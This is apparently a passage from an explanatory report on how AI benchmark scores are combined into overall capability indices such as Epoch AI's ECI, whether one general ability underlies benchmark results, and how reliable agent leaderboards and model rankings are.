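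The noise estimates can lower a specialist model's overall score further. If scores on a benchmark follow the general pattern closely, the fit assigns it little noise and a lot of weight. A benchmark that tests an unusual skill fits the pattern badly, so it gets more noise and less weight, and a model that excels at that skill gains little from it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports deviations from the pattern on two benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

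Epoch AI's data from September 2026 include a plausible case. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has an ECI of 96 (90% interval 84 to 103). Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size released on the same day in November 2023, has an ECI of 117 (110 to 120). Yi-34B may have been the stronger model overall, but an ECI of 96 also puts DeepSeek Coder level with LLaMA 7B, a much smaller general model released nine months earlier. That comparison is an unreliable guide for someone choosing a programming assistant.

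The opposite error is possible too. If the developer of the programming model in the example published only its coding score and similar ones, the fit would put the model at 160.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A software score of 164 means the model does as well on software benchmarks as a typical model with an overall ECI of 164. To get a separate index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167).

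### Scores in late 2026

According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a rough tie with Fable 5.2 at the top.

Progress has been fast since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release and found a rise of 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The paper's 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 13 points on the current scale, although it covers both kinds of model. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress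 at the recent rate.

The same line projected a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Part of the gap between its score and the projection may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch AI refits all the data together whenever new results arrive, which shifts the scores of older models.

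| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 (September) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June) | 162.5 (September) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 (early autumn) | 166 (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 (early autumn) | 169 (November) |

The June scores come from ProPakistani, a news site, and the October score from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. All four models gained between 1.5 and 3 points, though the models themselves did not change. New benchmark results can raise a model's score directly or by changing the estimated distance between the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If that distance shrank by 5% and nothing else changed, a model at 170 would move to about 171. Epoch AI also estimated its intervals differently in September, by refitting resampled data, so a change of method may account for part of the movement. The projection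 of 168 came from the September data and would probably be a little higher on the November scale.

Small leads need the same caution. In the September data, Fable 5 scored 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9). Fable 5 held the record by 0.8 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. Uncertainty is much smaller near the anchors, where GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 (interval 148.6 to 150.8).

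The trend may not apply to all kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the training behind reasoning models suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The scale has no maximum, and no point on it marks the level at which a model can do a person's job.

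### Anthropic's internal version

Epoch AI publishes its code, and Anthropic has adapted it for its own use. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, includes scores from an internal "fork", or modified copy, of the index (Anthropic, 2026). According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic combined results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have results on both the internal and the external benchmarks. Like Q in the example of models P, Q and R, these models link the two sets, but there are so few of them that the link is weak and the scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders also cannot check the internal benchmarks.

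Anthropic still reported the measure in its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, predicted time horizons from values read off Anthropic's chart. It predicted a time horizon of 40 hours for Mythos Preview, which METR could not have confirmed because the longest task in its test at the time took 30 hours.

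The consultant also found a mistake in the scale. Anthropic had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October. Its first chart put the October version at 130 instead of the June one, but the October version scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake widened the gap between the two models from 15.7 points to 20, and a model at 160 would have appeared at about 162.7. Anthropic corrected the scale in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7.

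## Whether one number is enough: correlation and reliability studies

Epoch AI's index assumes that a single ability underlies a model's results on different tests. A plain average needs a similar assumption, because an average of unrelated skills would be a poor guide to any of them. Even if the skills are related, a score can't reliably rank models if a slightly different set of tasks would have changed their order. Researchers use correlations and factor analysis to look for a shared ability, and reliability studies to measure how stable the rankings are.

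### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common and sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median Spearman rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At these medians, if scores are roughly bell-shaped, two benchmarks put about four out of five pairs of models in the same order when they share a category, and about three out of four when they don't. Epoch AI gives this agreement as the reason for a single capability scale.

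With only five models in common, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more turns up by chance about one time in nine, so the figure for a single pair of benchmarks can be far off. The median is safer, but release dates inflate it. Six invented models show how:

| Model | Released | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
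| E | 2025 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the models' ranking on coding is the reverse of their ranking on mathematics, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all six models it is 0.54, because every 2025 model scores higher than every 2023 model on both tests. The correlation between the scores themselves is 0.95.

In a real example from Epoch AI, METR's time-horizon test covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which almost any test would rank in a similar order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that benchmarks can rank them differently. Someone choosing between current models needs the correlation among models released around the same time, which is probably lower than 0.68.

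### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then finds further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If one ability explained all the differences in scores, a single sum, or component, would account for nearly all the variance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it behaves much like a plain average. The twelve largest range from 0.30 on GPQA Diamond to 0.19 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. This may make the general component look a little larger than it is, because the filled-in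 scores follow the pattern of the observed ones.

Epoch AI checked which components were more than noise by comparing them with components from random data of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis. Apart from the general component, only one stood out, and it was borderline. It gives positive weight to tests of agents that use a computer or do office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

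Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. In the contingent world, developers have to work for each gain on each benchmark, and progress on existing tasks helps little with a new kind of task.

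Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would check whether scores on an unusual task that no developer had trained for follow the general component. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

### Taking out the time trend

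Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows the idea of a general factor from research on human intelligence. People's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and one component, the general factor, typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. He collected scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main set, which included MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Across those 19 models, the largest component explained 90% of the variance.

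He then adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of the largest component fell from 90% to 77%. Unlike the six models in the table above, real models that were good for their date at one thing tended to be good at the others too. However, a straight line fits poorly when scores level off near 100, so some of the time trend probably remains.

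The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. On the same five benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to developers specialising, but with so few models, a different selection of releases could have changed either figure considerably. He reports a further drop to 64% after September 2024, based on only four models and four benchmarks. In his simulations with seven models and four benchmarks, the largest component explained at least 64% of the variance one time in twenty even when scores were unrelated, and this would happen more often with four models.

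When Krakauer subtracted the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain one skill at the expense of another. This conclusion is doubtful because, with five benchmarks, the subtraction alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The general component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average, and a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) at 0.53, which suggests two clusters of related skills.

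### Taking out model size

Larger models tend to do better on everything, so size can also make it look as if models have a general ability. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines this using Open LLM Leaderboard accuracies for 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after the thesis subtracted the accuracy predicted from the number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

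The thesis then used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, assumes that each task score is a mixture of shared abilities and something specific to the task, such as an odd answer format. The analysis needed five factors, one of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The thesis regards that factor as largely a proxy for size because size explains 47% of its variation. Its preferred factor model instead lets size influence the abilities directly and converts accuracy to a log-odds scale with a correction for guessing. In this model, the dominant factor splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

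This result comes from converting the scale rather than from accounting for size. With the conversion and without the size variable, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The three factors also still correlate with size. The choice between percentages and log-odds can therefore determine whether one factor looks dominant. The preferred model predicted the best models' scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

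Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and all six of its benchmarks. They worked with answers to single questions and compared six possible structures, ranging from one ability for everything to six unrelated abilities. They preferred a structure called bifactor, in which each answer depends on a general ability g and on an ability s that belongs to the benchmark alone:

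probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·g + c·s − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a and c set how strongly the question depends on each ability. A version with six unrelated abilities predicted held-out answers as well as the bifactor version but could not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. A version with a single ability predicted the answers slightly less well. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues chose the bifactor structure because it predicted answers well and also reproduced the correlations.

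General ability rose steadily with model size. Most benchmark-specific abilities hardly depended on size, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a test that rewards knowledge. Training a model to follow instructions sharply raised its specific ability for IFEval and lowered its specific ability for MuSR, a story-based reasoning test. A plain average of six benchmarks combines these opposite effects, so two models with the same average can have quite different abilities.

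Hardy, Reuel and colleagues also ranked the models by general ability alone, after adjusting for influences such as who had uploaded the model. About 83% of pairs stayed in the same order (τ = 0.66), and about 90% of the top 1% stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. The researchers attribute the changes to noise in the leaderboard. Part of the change, though, occurs simply because a ranking by general ability ignores gains on a single benchmark, such as one for following instructions, a real skill that a user may want the average to reward.

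### Why studies count different numbers of abilities

Other analyses also found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took results for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in a collection called WILD, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tried every number of abilities from one to twelve and chose four.

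A four-axis version of Epoch AI's index, from August 2026, covers people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. The index gives each test-taker four ability scores and weights them separately for each benchmark. The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests.

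The data alone were not enough to determine these axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the program reached different solutions. The runs agreed on the axes only after the builders added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The question-answering axis is partly an artifact of release dates, because nobody has run the tests that define it on recent models.

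| Analysis | Data | Share of the largest dimension | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% | 1, and a borderline second |
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD | almost 70% | up to 3 |
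| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 19 tasks, 4,395 models | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Hardy, Reuel and colleagues | 6 benchmarks, over 4,000 models | not comparable | 1 general, 6 specific |
| Four-axis version of Epoch AI's index | models and people | not comparable | 4 |

The number of models explains much of the difference. Krakauer's simulations show that with 19 models and five benchmarks, a second component would need to explain about 30% of the variance to stand out from chance, and his explained 7%. With 4,395 models and 19 tasks, about 6% is enough. A small sample will therefore nearly always yield one ability, however many there are.

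The results also depend on which models and tests are included. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the test-takers differ. If every model in a sample writes grammatical English, grammar will not appear as a factor, and neither will a skill that they all lack. Human abilities have a stable structure, but the population of models changes every few months. Epoch AI's analysis relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics tests, which makes finding a single dimension more likely.

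The ADeLe Team defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. Comparing these demands with the ability profiles of 15 models predicted reasonably well how the models would do on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the method assigned the solved question a higher probability of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A profile is more useful than a single score for anyone with a specific task in mind, but someone still has to choose the abilities.

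Nearly all of these studies find a large common dimension, though they differ on what other dimensions exist. An overall score is therefore a fair summary of broad differences, such as those between generations of models. It is less useful for comparing models from the same period that differ mainly in what they specialise in.

### The reliability of agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which a model works through a task with software tools. A program called a scaffold keeps track of the state of the task, offers the tools and turns the model's text into actions. The main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and covered nine benchmarks, 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 29,923 attempts at tasks.

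They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores by its source. For a ranking of models,

reliability = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences + noise that could change the order)

with both quantities measured as variances. Noise includes a model's special affinity for one benchmark, one scaffold or one task. A reliability of 1 means that new tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind would leave the ranking as it is.

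A simplified example, without scaffolds, shows why the number of benchmarks matters. Suppose lasting differences and affinities for a benchmark each have a variance of 1, and a single task adds noise with a variance of 9.

| Design | Noise from benchmarks | Noise from tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 90 tasks | 1 | 9/90 = 0.1 | 1 / 2.1 = 0.48 |
| 1 benchmark, 360 tasks | 1 | 9/360 = 0.025 | 1 / 2.025 = 0.49 |
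| 9 benchmarks, 10 tasks each | 1/9 = 0.11 | 9/90 = 0.1 | 1 / 1.21 = 0.83 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks on the same benchmark hardly helps, because all of them share the same benchmark-specific affinity. Spreading the original 90 tasks over nine benchmarks averages the affinities out.

The real data gave similar results. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. Reliability here is the squared correlation between the measured and the lasting differences, so the correlation rises from about 0.66 to 0.87. This strongly supports using suites over single benchmarks, but at a reliability of 0.75, many models ranked next to each other still have nearly even odds of swapping places. Spreading tasks across benchmarks also saves money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark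 would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

Scaffolds limit how much adding tasks can improve the reliability of a model ranking. Within single benchmarks, the reliability of a ranking of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.10. The reliability of a ranking of model-scaffold combinations was between 0.94 and 0.99. A buyer who will use one of the tested combinations can therefore trust the ranking far more than a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general.

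Hardy, Azam and colleagues checked their estimates of models' lasting ability against four benchmarks that they had left out of the fit. On all four, ranking the models by these estimates matched the benchmark's own ranking better than ranking them by a simple average of scores. Kendall's τ averaged 0.789 for the estimates and 0.463 for the simple average.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain because three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models. The fourth, on SWE-bench Verified, involved 20 models, and the figures were 0.765 and 0.565. SWE-bench Verified is also closely related to a benchmark in the fitted set, so it is an easier test than an entirely new benchmark. Missing results may explain part of the advantage, because only nine models had results on all nine benchmarks, and a simple average doesn't account for which results are missing, while the statistical estimate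 does.

### How much of a ranking is certain

Statistical uncertainty in a ranking also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, showed this on MMLU using 15 models, 100 wordings of the prompt and 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They tested whether one model in each pair was better by more than chance would explain, corrected for the number of tests, and used the results to give each model a range of possible ranks. For example, a model that is significantly worse than three of the other 14 and significantly better than eight has a rank between 4 and 7.

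They repeated the calculation with different units:

| One observation is | Observations per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a single answer | 570,000 | the models separate clearly |
| a prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | nearly the same |
| a subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | ranges overlap, and three models could be fourth |

One model's average lead over another is the same in every row, and only the uncertainty changes. This is because the lead varies more from subject to subject than from wording to wording. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the difference, since drawing 57 of the 100 wordings at random still gave clear ranks.

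If one model's lead over another varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error of the average lead over 57 subjects is 7/√57, or about 0.9 points. A lead of less than about 1.9 points could then be due to the choice of subjects. If single answers are treated as independent observations, with a standard deviation of 60 points, the standard error is 0.08 and a lead of 0.2 points looks certain. This second calculation is valid only for claims about these exact questions and wordings. A claim about general knowledge has to account for other subjects the builders could have chosen.

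Statistical significance is also easy to reach with so many observations. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a lead exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 points of accuracy. Under that rule, models in the middle of the MMLU ranking, where scores are close together, can differ significantly and still count as equal.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares models on single subjects and then predicts a model's rank on a subject that the test doesn't contain. In abstract algebra, none of the 15 models was distinguishable from the others, while high school macroeconomics separated them into groups. Neuhof and Benjamini built the predictions from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. Llama-3-70B-Instruct kept a steady rank, but the other models' ranks varied by subject. The intervals were designed to contain the true rank only 45%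 of the time, which kept them narrower than more cautious intervals would have been.

The same reasoning applies to suites with few tasks. DeBERTa's lead of 0.09 points over people on SuperGLUE is an average of eight differences that range from −4.1 to +9.1. If the eight tasks are a sample of those the builders could have chosen, the standard error of the lead is about 1.5 points, and the lead would have to be about 3.7 points to be significant. The gap between two models of similar design varies less from task to task, so a smaller lead would be significant.
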